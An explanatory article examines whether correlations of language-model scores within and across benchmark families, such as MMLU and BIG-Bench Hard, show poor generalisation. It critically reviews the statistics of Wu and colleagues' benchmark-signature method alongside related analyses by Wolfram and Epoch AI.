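# Do correlations within and across benchmark families show that language models generalise poorly?

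## What are benchmark families, benchmark correlations and knowledge propagation?

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Researchers compare these models by giving them the same tests, called benchmarks, and a benchmark correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) reported that models' scores on the history questions in MMLU, a well-known collection of tests, correlated more strongly with their scores on MMLU's chemistry questions than with their scores on a history test from elsewhere. They took this and similar results to suggest that generalisation and knowledge propagation in language models are limited, meaning that models may cope badly with questions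 unlike those they trained on, and that what they learn may not spread far to related questions.

A person who knows history should do well on any fair history exam, whoever set it, so two history exams should rank a class of students in much the same order. It would be surprising if the rankings depended more on the exam's publisher than on its subject. Whether a similar pattern in language models' benchmark scores shows poor generalisation depends on how researchers build the benchmarks and compute the correlations.

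### Two benchmark families

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of questions that a model gets right. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers tend to treat that percentage as the ability itself, taking a good score on mathematics problems as proof that a model can reason mathematically. The inference is often reasonable, but a test is different from the skill it is meant to measure, and most of the dispute over Wu and colleagues' claim is about that difference.

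*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the American medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, which many universities use for postgraduate admissions. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, and each question has four options. For example, one high school chemistry question asks whether water dissolves every chloride, bromide and iodide (A), every sulfate (B), every hydroxide (C) or every compound containing ammonium (D, the correct answer).

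Another question, from high school world history, quotes a passage from an 1884 speech by Otto von Bismarck on the insecurity of workers' lives, then asks which of four issues he might have been reacting to. The two questions have almost no content in common, but the model receives both in the same format. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, each prompt began with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D and counted the most probable letter as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. By mid-2024, several leading models had reached about 88%.

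BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected tasks that were hard for the models of the day. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the selection rules. Suzgun's group dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no recorded human scores. They kept only multiple-choice tasks and tasks scored by exact string match. Finally, they removed every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. This left 23 tasks. They randomly sampled up to 250 questions from each subtask, for a total of 6,511.

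One of the 23 tasks is to evaluate expressions in Boolean logic, where every statement is either true or false. One sample question uses the expression "not ( ( not not True ) )". The two inner "nots" cancel, which leaves True, and the outer one turns it into False. Other tasks involve spotting which of two sentences is sarcastic, naming the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce, and reading facts from a small table about penguins.

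A benchmark family is a group of tests published together, with the same makers and broadly the same format and scoring. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are each a family, and each MMLU subject or BIG-Bench Hard task is one test within its family. Wu and colleagues call each of these tests a benchmark, which is why they count 89. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the MMLU tests for breadth, and Suzgun and colleagues chose the BIG-Bench Hard tests for difficulty, so neither group was selecting for similar subjects.

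The two families overlap in places. MMLU has a formal logic subject, where one question asks whether two symbolic formulas are equivalent, contradictory, merely consistent or inconsistent. BIG-Bench Hard has a task called Formal Fallacies, where the model must decide whether a conclusion written in ordinary English follows from its premises. Both test logic, so this cross-family pair is much closer in subject than some within-family pairs, such as MMLU's formal logic and nutrition.

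The word "family" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to models as well as benchmarks. Kearns's Llama 3.1 family is a set of models of different sizes from the same developer, Meta, while the MATH family in Wolfram's *Do LLM's learn transferable skills?* (2024) is a set of mathematics tests. Wu and colleagues use the phrase "model family" in a section heading but compare families of benchmarks in the text beneath it.

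### From a table of scores to a correlation

Benchmark correlations are calculated from a score matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Wu and colleagues' matrix has 32 models. Kearns's has 4,395 models and 19 tests, all from BIG-Bench Hard, with scores taken from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of test results for freely downloadable models. The much smaller matrix below uses invented scores to show the method. The number in brackets is the model's rank on that test.

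| Model | MMLU history | MMLU chemistry | History test from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% (1) | 64% (2) | 61% (3) |
| B | 78% (2) | 69% (1) | 70% (1) |
| C | 71% (3) | 58% (3) | 49% (5) |
| D | 65% (4) | 51% (4) | 66% (2) |
| E | 60% (5) | 43% (5) | 55% (4) |

Spearman's rho, the coefficient that Wu and colleagues use, sets the scores aside and compares the rankings. For each model, take the difference *d* between its ranks on the two tests and square it. Add up the squares over all *n* models. If no two models tie, then

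ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With five models, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. The models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on MMLU history and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on MMLU chemistry, with only A and B swapped. The differences in rank are −1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and their squares add up to 2, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9.

On the other history test the same models rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. Subtracting these ranks from the MMLU history ranks gives −2, 1, −2, 2, 1. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so rho is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. A rho of 1 means that the two tests put the models in the same order, −1 means that they put them in opposite orders, and a value near 0 means that the order on one test is little help in predicting the order on the other.

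In this example, the within-family correlation is 0.9 and the cross-family correlation is 0.3, even though only the cross-family pair shares a subject. Wu and colleagues' claim is based on the same pattern, but the example exaggerates it, since they found high correlations between almost all their tests.

Five models are also far too few for real use. They could finish the second history test in 120 possible orders, and 41 of those would give a rho of 0.3 or more, so a random order would produce a rho that high about a third of the time.

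Studies in this literature also use Pearson's r and Kendall's tau. Pearson's r is calculated from the scores themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that the two tests order alike minus the share that they order differently. For the invented scores, r is 0.94 for the within-family pair and 0.33 for the cross-family pair, and tau is 0.8 and 0.2. Rho, r and tau support much the same conclusion here, but their values are not interchangeable. A tau of 0.8 from one study may reflect closer agreement than a rho of 0.8 from another.

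Kearns prefers Spearman's rho for two reasons. Earlier work on model size suggests that scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, so the relationship between scores on two tests may not be linear. He also wants to know whether the same models do best on every test, and rho compares rankings. But rho ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Two models at 88.1% and 88.3% are one rank apart, and so are two models at 60% and 80% if no other model scores between them. Rho also ignores the overall level of scores, so if every model gained ten points on chemistry, the correlation with history would not change.

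### What happens inside a model

The claim that models generalise poorly is about what they do with their training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, a model is trained on a very large body of general text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a given passage. It is the geometric mean, over all the tokens in the passage, of 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four therefore has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity generally means that the training data included similar text, and Wu and colleagues use it as a sign of what a model was trained on.

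Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more selective set of material. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning to measure what it had learned in pretraining. For comparison, they also tested UnifiedQA, which its developers had fine-tuned on other collections of questions and answers. It scored 48.9%, five points above GPT-3, with about one sixteenth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) give every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before they compare scores on it.

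Generalisation means doing well on questions that differ from those a model trained on. For example, a model trained to add two-digit numbers generalises if it can also add five-digit ones. The new questions may differ only in wording or in almost every respect.

Transfer is how much training a model on one set of questions changes its performance on another. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on chemistry questions and its score on a history test rises from 50% to 54%. If nothing else about the model or the test conditions has changed, the transfer is four percentage points. If the history score had instead fallen to 47%, the transfer would have been negative three percentage points.

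Knowledge propagation is a narrower idea. It is the spread of a learned fact to other questions whose answers depend on it. Suppose a model learns from a news story that a company has moved its head office from Lyon to Turin. If the model answers "Italy" when asked which country the head office is in, the new fact has propagated. If it still answers "France", the fact has not propagated, even if the model correctly names the city in response to a dozen different wordings of that question. A model can therefore generalise across phrasings while failing to propagate what it knows.

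A benchmark correlation measures none of these three directly. It compares different models at one moment, whereas transfer happens within a single model, between one test and the next. Wolfram wanted to know, for example, whether training a model to be good at formal logic also makes it better at informal argument. He writes that the obvious experiment is to train several models on different material and test each of them in both areas, but that this would take many training runs and, realistically, have to use small models. So he instead correlated the scores of more than 1,000 models that developers had already released. These models differ in size and training text as well as in how well they reason, and any such difference can make two scores rise or fall together without transfer between the skills.

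## Which study made the claim, and what did it find?

Like Wolfram, Wu and colleagues studied models that developers had already released. They wanted to know which benchmarks overlap, meaning that they require much the same abilities. Researchers usually look for overlap by correlating scores, but Wu and colleagues considered score correlations misleading and proposed a new measure, the benchmark signature. They make their remark about generalisation in passing, while discussing why the two measures give different results.

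### The models and the tests

All 32 models are free to download. The oldest are three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the largest is the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The rest include four Qwen3 models from Alibaba, three Llama models from Meta and three Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. None matched the strongest commercial models of 2025, but their abilities still vary widely. GPT-2 does little better than chance on MMLU, while the best models answer most of its questions correctly. This range raises correlations throughout the score matrix, because the newer models beat GPT-2 at almost everything.

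Nearly all the tests come from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The others are MBPP (short programming problems), IFEval (following explicit instructions about the answer) and, in the conference version, AbsenceBench (identifying what is missing from a text). An earlier version of the paper includes 88 tests, and the conference version includes 89. Wu and colleagues ran every model through the same evaluation software and kept each benchmark's usual scoring rule, which for MBPP is the share of programs that work at the first attempt.

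### Three measures of overlap

The simplest measure compares the wording of the questions. An embedding model called MPNet turns a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each pair of tests, Wu and colleagues joined all the questions in the smaller test, cut the text to MPNet's maximum length, and turned it into one list. They did the same with random samples of questions from the larger test. The overlap is the average cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The measure is rough because the cut leaves only the opening questions of a long test.

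The score measure is the Spearman correlation between two columns of the score matrix, calculated across 32 models instead of the five in the invented example above.

A benchmark signature is a set of about 30 words from ordinary text, each with the passage before it, on which a model's perplexity best predicts its score on the test. If models that predict certain medical passages well also do well on a medical test, those passages may show what the test requires. Two tests overlap to the extent that the same models predict both signatures well.

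### How to build a signature

The text comes from RedPajama, an open pretraining dataset of web pages, code, scientific papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Wu and colleagues split a sample of one billion tokens at the spaces. They gave each piece up to 30 preceding pieces as context and recorded the model's perplexity on the last token only. They had also tried 30-word chunks and whole documents, but single tokens gave a wider spread of correlations with test scores, and so more extreme values to choose from.

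They then kept one piece in 50, which left about 16.9 million. (Their appendix gives the starting pool as 8.45 billion, but the true figure is probably 845 million, because a fiftieth of 8.45 billion would be 169 million, and a sample of one billion tokens could hardly contain eight billion words.) The result is a table of perplexities with 32 rows, one for each model, and 16.9 million columns.

For each test, they then screened the columns by correlating each one with the models' scores. They used a rank-based coefficient that Tristan Thrush and colleagues had devised for choosing pretraining data. The tokens it picks overlap 99.5% with those picked by Spearman's rho. They kept the 1% of tokens with the highest correlations and the 1% with the lowest, or about 338,000 in all. Both groups are useful because a token can predict success by being either easy or hard for the good models.

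From these candidates, a procedure called forward selection builds a linear regression, a weighted sum of perplexities that comes as close as possible to the models' scores. It starts with no tokens and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. For a linear regression, leaving out a constant,

AIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

where *n* is the number of models, *k* is the number of tokens in the regression, and RSS is the sum of its squared errors. Lower is better. Each new token lowers the first term by improving the fit and raises the second by 2, so the procedure stops when no remaining token improves the fit by enough to pay for itself. It usually stops at around 30 tokens.

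To compare two tests, Wu and colleagues standardised each model's perplexities by subtracting that model's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then averaged these values over each test's signature, which gave each model one score per test. They measured the overlap between the tests as the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores across the 32 models.

### What the measures showed

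The overlap between two tests' question texts usually lay between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not the tests belonged to the same category. Scores correlated strongly for almost all pairs of tests. The strongest correlations formed two blocks, which matched the two large benchmark families and also two question formats, but not subjects. Correlations within a family or format were around 0.8, and Wu and colleagues found them significantly higher than those across families or formats. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the values and checks whether one group tends to rank above the other. It assumes that the 3,828 possible pairs are independent, although each of the 88 benchmark tests appears in 87 of them.

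The example of MMLU history and chemistry comes from these results. Wu and colleagues described family and format as having a stronger effect than a shared category.

For signatures, by contrast, the difference between within-family and cross-family overlap was close to zero and not significant. Signature overlap was higher between tests of the same function, the paper's term for a broad ability such as mathematics, logic or coding. In the 88-test version, it averaged 0.285 within a function and 0.087 across functions. Mathematics and logic overlapped at 0.21, which Wu and colleagues found natural, since mathematical problems often require logic. Coding overlapped least with the other functions, perhaps because models learn it from specialised sources such as the code-sharing website GitHub.

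They also checked whether the tests in each narrower category overlapped more with each other than with tests outside it. They drew 10,000 random resamples to estimate how likely each difference was to arise by chance.

| Category | Overlap within the category, relative to overlap across categories | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | +42% | 0.00 |
| Social science | +41% | 0.00 |
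| Reasoning | +21% | 0.00 |
| Medicine | +6% | 0.54 |
| Business | +2% | 0.70 |
| Language | −10% | 0.15 |
| World knowledge | −17% | 0.01 |
| Humanities | −46% | 0.00 |

The humanities result raises doubts about the new measure because it implies that tests of history, law and philosophy have much less in common with each other than with tests of other subjects. Wu and colleagues suggest that the figures for humanities, language and world knowledge are low because these tests deal with many different cultures and aspects of language. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. The same pattern in score correlations would have looked like another reason to distrust them.

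### From the scores to limited generalisation

Wu and colleagues concluded that models' scores may depend more on surface features such as question format than on what a test is about. They took this to suggest that "generalization and knowledge-propagation in LLMs are limited" and that current tests may underestimate what models can do at their best. They attributed the underestimate to confusing performance (what a model scores under given test conditions) with competence (what it can do under favourable ones).

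These two conclusions are in tension. If an unfamiliar format lowers a model's score, the model may know the answer and fail to show it. That would be a failure to generalise across formats, but it would not show whether learning a fact helps the model answer related questions. Knowledge propagation is also hard to detect in this design because Wu and colleagues never followed a particular fact from when a model learned it to a question that depended on it.

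Wu and colleagues offered other explanations for the pattern in the scores. Post-training, the fine-tuning that developers do after pretraining, may suit a model to some kinds of test more than others. Contamination could also raise a model's scores across a family, because training data that included one MMLU subject probably included others. They also noted that every test requires common skills such as reading, comprehension and following instructions. Common skills explain why scores correlate so highly in general, but they would explain the higher correlations within a family only if they differed from one family to the next. Wu and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other or against poor generalisation.

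The abstract of the November 2025 version mentioned limits in generalisation, but neither abstract connected with the ICLR publication does. On the conference website, Wu and colleagues describe score-based results as "strongly shaped" by factors such as question format, while in the abstract of the published record they write only that such factors "influenced" them. Authors often cut abstracts for space, so omitting the remark about generalisation is not a retraction, but it does suggest that Wu and colleagues see the signatures as their main result and the remark as secondary.

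### The missing comparison

A study needs tests that share a subject but come from different families to show that family matters more than subject. Wu and colleagues had almost none. Their list includes MMLU's tests of European, American and world history and of prehistory, but no history test from outside MMLU. BIG-Bench Hard has tasks on deduction, sarcasm, word order and calendar dates, and the remaining benchmarks cover programming, instructions and missing text, so it is unclear which other history test they compared with MMLU history. If it was another MMLU test, the comparison was within one family and is not evidence of differences between families.

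The whole set of tests has the same gap. Under the study's labels, the tests of mathematics and scientific knowledge all come from MMLU, as do both example logic tests. The tests of language, world knowledge and reasoning come from BIG-Bench Hard. Coding, instruction following and detecting missing information each have their own benchmark. Two tests with the same label therefore almost always belong to the same family. Some tests from different families do share a subject but have different labels. For example, MMLU's formal logic test is labelled logic, while BIG-Bench Hard's Boolean expressions test is labelled reasoning.

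Wu and colleagues expected correlations within and across families to be similar, because they thought each family was diverse enough to cover nearly everything. But MMLU consists mostly of exam questions that require learned facts, while BIG-Bench Hard consists mostly of puzzles that a model can solve from the information in the question. Some models may be better at remembering facts and others at solving puzzles. Scores would then correlate more within each family than across the two, even if every model applied its knowledge equally well to all exams and its reasoning equally well to all puzzles.

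The study also cannot separate the effect of benchmark family from that of question format. Its multiple-choice group is the same as its list of MMLU tests, and its true-or-false group consists of six BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so comparing the two formats means comparing MMLU with part of BIG-Bench Hard. Separating family from format would require tests from one family in several formats, or the same questions in more than one format, as in the experiments described under "How much does the form of the question matter?"

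A few within-family pairs also correlate for trivial reasons. The MMLU list includes four combined scores, for humanities, social sciences, STEM and "other", alongside the subjects that make them up, so world history counts once by itself and again as part of humanities. Pairs of a combined score and one of its own subjects make up only about 3% of the MMLU pairs, so they cannot account for much of the difference between families. The BIG-Bench Hard list counts logical deduction with three, five and seven objects as three separate tests, and does the same with a task about tracking shuffled objects. It also includes global facts, an MMLU subject, by mistake.

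### Do signatures remove a bias or add noise?

Wu and colleagues take the absence of a family effect in the signatures as a sign that the effect in the scores is a bias. The absence reassures them because they expected no family effect and believe that signatures come close to the true overlap. This reasoning is circular, because they trust the signature partly because it shows no family effect, and they distrust the family effect partly because the signature does not show it. The signature needs independent evidence to support it, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

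The regression has far too many free parameters for 32 models. A weighted sum of 31 tokens plus a constant can match any 32 scores exactly, and the typical signature has about 30 tokens. Even 30 random tokens with no connection to the test would be expected to explain about 97% of the variation in scores among the models used in the fit.

AIC should stop the procedure earlier, but here it cannot. With 32 models, adding a token improves the AIC if it reduces the squared error by about 6%. Among 338,000 candidates, at least one will nearly always do so by chance. After 15 tokens, so little variation remains unexplained that even a random token would reduce the error by that much on average.

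Chance also has a large effect before the regression begins. If the 16.9 million perplexities were pure noise, unrelated to the scores and to each other, the best of them would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with any list of 32 scores. Real perplexities rise and fall together, so the effective number of independent candidates is much smaller, but even 10,000 would be enough to produce a chance correlation above 0.6. Wu and colleagues defend their screening step with a theorem that, under certain conditions, such a screen will probably keep the truly informative predictors, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will remove the uninformative ones.

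Statisticians know this problem from genetics. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, used data from 90 people to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method selected 25 of these, and the regression's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the gene's actual activity. To judge whether this was a discovery, they compared it with the best fit that chance could produce when the predictors are unrelated to the outcome. The chance fit improves with a larger pool of candidate predictors, more selected predictors and fewer data points. A signature involves a much larger pool, slightly more selected predictors and about a third as many data points.

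The examples that Wu and colleagues print look like a mixture of real connections and luck. The medicine signature includes "unexplained", from the end of a passage about monitoring the heart rhythm of patients on methadone. But the coding signature includes "evil", from a discussion of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and the mathematics example comes from an economics text about prices. They observe that only the knowledge signature matches actual knowledge, and suggest that language models may organise meaning differently from people, though chance selection would produce much the same oddities.

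The weights are also puzzling. If familiarity with the right text leads to better scores, lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so the weights should be negative. But five of the seven printed examples, including those for medicine and coding, have positive weights. These don't refute the idea, because weights can change sign in a regression with many related predictors, but they don't support it either.

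#### Predictions for new models

The best evidence for signatures comes from predicting the scores of models that the regression has not seen. Wu and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 27 tests when each size of a task is counted separately. They set one model aside, fit the regression to the others, predicted the missing model's scores, and repeated this for every model. The average error was 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points, compared with 0.181 for a baseline that always predicts the mean score.

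A test like this is fair only if the researchers choose the predictive tokens again each time, without the missing model. Otherwise they are choosing tokens partly on the basis of the scores those tokens are meant to predict. Researchers who search for disease markers among thousands of genes have faced the same problem. According to *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, the bias is most severe when researchers choose genes from the entire dataset and then use them in cross-validation. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* describes an experiment in which this mistake led to perfect classification of completely fake data.

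Wu and colleagues also ran a stricter check that avoids selection bias. They chose tokens with 27 models and predicted the scores of two others, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-rw-7B. The average errors were 0.068 and 0.072, about the same as in the leave-one-out test. Removing the four Qwen3 models and the one Falcon model from the main list leaves exactly 27, so Wu and colleagues may have excluded models related to the two test models, which would make the check stricter still. Selection bias is therefore unlikely to explain most of the predictive success.

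The regression's success does not show that each signature captures something particular to its test. Perplexity is a good guide to a model's overall strength, and strong models do better on nearly every test, so a regression could beat the mean by a wide margin just by distinguishing Gemma 3 from GPT-2. A harder baseline would predict each score from the model's average on the other tests.

Wu and colleagues considered whether signatures reflected only a general ability. If they did, the researchers reasoned, the tokens from one BIG-Bench Hard test's signature should predict the scores on another test well. Instead, the average error was 0.223, worse than guessing the mean, while a test's own signature gave an error of 0.021. They concluded that each signature holds information specific to its test.

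Overfitting is a more likely explanation. Scores on different BIG-Bench Hard tests correlate strongly, so anything that predicts one of them for new models should also predict the others better than the mean does. A regression with 30 weights fitted to 32 models can easily do worse than the mean on new models, because it fits noise in the old ones. Either way, the two errors may not be comparable. The error of 0.021 is less than a third of the leave-one-out error, so it was probably measured on models already used to choose or weight the tokens. The error of 0.223 is very unlikely to have been measured on such models, because a regression this flexible would have matched their scores closely whichever tokens it used.

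#### Where the family effect disappears

Wu and colleagues fit the regression to the same scores that contain the family effect, and its weighted sums come close to those scores on the models used to build it. If they had correlated the weighted sums for different tests, they would have recovered roughly the original correlations, including the family effect. The effect disappears only in the last step, where they drop the weights and take a plain average of standardised perplexities.

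Dropping the weights discards much of the information in the regression. For example, a signature might have two tokens, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight of the same size. If a strong model has standardised perplexities of +1 and −1 on them, and a weak model has −1 and +1, the weighted sum distinguishes the models, but the plain average is zero for both.

The standardisation also removes most of the overall difference between strong and weak models, because it subtracts each model's mean perplexity. That difference stays in the scores and is probably the main reason they correlate so highly. Signature overlaps near 0.1 and score correlations near 0.8 therefore measure different things, and the overlaps are not a less biased version of the correlations. The authors could have made a like-for-like comparison by subtracting each model's average score before correlating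 the tests, then looking for a family effect in what was left.

Noise would also shrink a family effect, even if there were no bias for the signature to correct. If the true correlations were 0.85 within families and 0.75 across them, and only a quarter of the variation in each signature average were real signal, the expected correlations would be about 0.21 and 0.19. The gap would shrink from 0.10 to about 0.02, small enough to be hidden by random differences between pairs.

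Signatures are partly reproducible, though. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure with Dolma, another large collection of training text, and the resulting table of overlaps between BIG-Bench Hard tests correlated at 0.895 with the original. When they replaced forward selection with lasso or elastic net, the overlaps between MMLU tests correlated at about 0.76 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for 50 tokens picked at random after screening. Increasing the sample from one billion tokens to ten billion left the pattern unchanged, but samples below 100 million tokens gave unstable results. The choice of text and selection method therefore matters less than one might expect with such a large pool of tokens.

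But all these checks use the same 32 models and the same scores. If a few models did unusually well on two tests by chance, every version of the procedure would search for tokens that fit that coincidence, and the same false overlap could appear each time. It would be more telling to divide the models into two groups, build the signatures separately in each, and see whether the same tests overlap. Another check would be to shuffle the scores among the models before building the signatures, to find out how much overlap, and how small a family effect, the procedure produces when there is no real pattern.

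## Do other collections of test scores show the same pattern?

Christopher Wolfram reported that scores group by benchmark family in *Do LLM's learn transferable skills?* in September 2024, about a year before Wu and colleagues. He used two larger collections of scores and drew a more cautious conclusion. Researchers have since analysed several other collections, but few of them sorted the tests in a way that could reveal a family effect.

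### Wolfram's two score matrices

Wolfram built his first matrix from the scores of 1,147 models on about 50 tests in the OpenLLM Leaderboard, hosted by the company Hugging Face. To include commercial models, he built a second matrix of about 75 models from HELM, a Stanford University project. For each matrix he calculated Pearson's r for every pair of tests and plotted the results as a coloured grid, with tests from the same family side by side.

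Almost every pair of tests correlated positively, and the correlations were stronger within many families. For example, models that did well on MATH's prealgebra test also did well on its geometry test. But the MATH tests did not correlate especially strongly with the BIG-Bench Hard tests that Wolfram considered mathematical, such as logical deduction, Boolean expressions and geometric shapes.

This resembles Wu and colleagues' result and has a similar weakness, because the two sets of tests differ in skill and scoring as well as in family. The geometric shapes task involves recognising a figure from drawing code, which has little to do with solving a geometry problem. The leaderboard also scored MATH by exact match and BIG-Bench Hard by a form of multiple-choice accuracy.

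The pattern was less clear in the HELM matrix. Mathematics tests formed a block, as did translation tests, but the legal reasoning tests in the LegalBench family did not, so tests published together don't always have scores that agree. Wolfram suggested that less knowledge might transfer between areas of law than between areas of mathematics, or that the legal tests might overlap less in the knowledge they require.

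MMLU's abstract algebra test also stood apart from the other mathematics tests. Wolfram thought it would be surprising if skills transferred to every mathematical topic except this one, so he took the result as a hint that the blocks might have another cause. Noise may be part of the explanation, because an MMLU subject can have as few as 100 questions. On a test of that length, a model that knows half the material will often score five points too high or too low by luck.

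Overall, Wolfram thought that some common cause, such as the number of parameters, raises or lowers a model's scores on everything. He called the blocks the best evidence for skill transfer in his data. But because he saw no sign of transfer between families, he suspected that the blocks had another cause, perhaps contamination that affected a whole family at once. Wu and colleagues later suggested such contamination too.

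He judged the blocks by eye and gave no average correlation within or across families, so it is hard to say how large the effect was. In a scratch section at the end, he also recalculated the Hugging Face matrix after subtracting each model's mean score. This is a sensible way to remove differences in the models' overall strength and see which tests still correlate, but he published the new matrix without comment.

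### Newer models, grouped by subject

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of benchmark results covering models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI calculated Spearman's rho for every pair of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same subject category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

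Epoch's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and its description of the method lists the two category figures in reverse order. The order given here fits Epoch's comment that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

Epoch sorted benchmarks by subject, not by family. Its categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so two mathematics tests from different makers count as a pair within a category. The result neither replicates nor refutes the family effect. It does suggest that subject has some influence on scores, and that influence may be larger than the gap of 0.11, because two tests in "other" may cover different subjects.

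The exact figures are unreliable because some pairs of benchmarks share very few models. With only five models, random rankings would give a rho of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two measures of how safely AI agents behave had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

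The other problem is the range of release dates, which raises correlations here as it does among Wu and colleagues' models. One of Epoch's benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025 and another covers only models released since December 2024, so the first will tend to show higher correlations whatever it measures.

### The general factor

If nearly all tests agree, a single number per model should summarise most of the score matrix. Researchers often check this with principal component analysis, or PCA. They first subtract each test's mean from its column. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights summing to 1. The second is the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's share of the variance is its variance divided by the sum of the columns' variances.

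In one simple case the share has a formula. If all *k* tests have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation *r*, with *r* above zero, then

share of the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For two tests with a correlation of 0.94, like the two MMLU tests in the invented example, the first component accounts for 97% of the variance. For 17 tests with a correlation of 0.73, it accounts for about 75%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing high correlations, not separate evidence that one ability explains them.

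Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. All its listed weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). Researchers call such a component a general factor because it reflects a tendency for models that are strong on one test to be strong on the others.

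Epoch compared each component with those from random data of the same shape, and only the second came close to standing out from the rest. It had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch took this as weak evidence that developers improve skills separately (its "contingent" world) rather than simply raising one underlying ability (its "deep" world).

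The method may partly explain the second component. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average from the most similar cases. If the cases most similar to a model come from the same developer, filling gaps this way makes that developer's models look more alike than they are.

Epoch also uses the general factor to compare models that have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale with a method from educational testing called item response theory. For each model and benchmark,

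expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the reasoning: accuracy should rise roughly in line with capability unless a test is far too easy or far too hard. An old model that took only easy tests and a new one that took only hard tests can share a scale because other models took both.

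The index's median rank correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, and the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96. High correlations are unsurprising because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

#### How many factors?

Other researchers have also found a general factor, but they disagree about how much of the variation in scores it explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) separates the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks into several skills, such as general language understanding and the comprehension of long documents. The two earlier studies that Kearns reviews found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests, and each needed more than one factor to explain its scores.

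If a single factor explained all the correlations between tests, the correlation between any two would equal the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.87 would correlate at about 0.76. Any agreement beyond that is a subject or family effect. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports closer agreement than a single factor predicted between MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from a different family. The paper attributes this to MMLU's science and mathematics questions. If that is right, it is a subject effect that crosses families, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues' remark would suggest.

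The largest of these matrices is by Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, although only 23% of the cells had a score. They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them, and two factors did this best. They also examined smaller matrices with no gaps:

| Benchmarks | Models | Share of first component | Share of first two |
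|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

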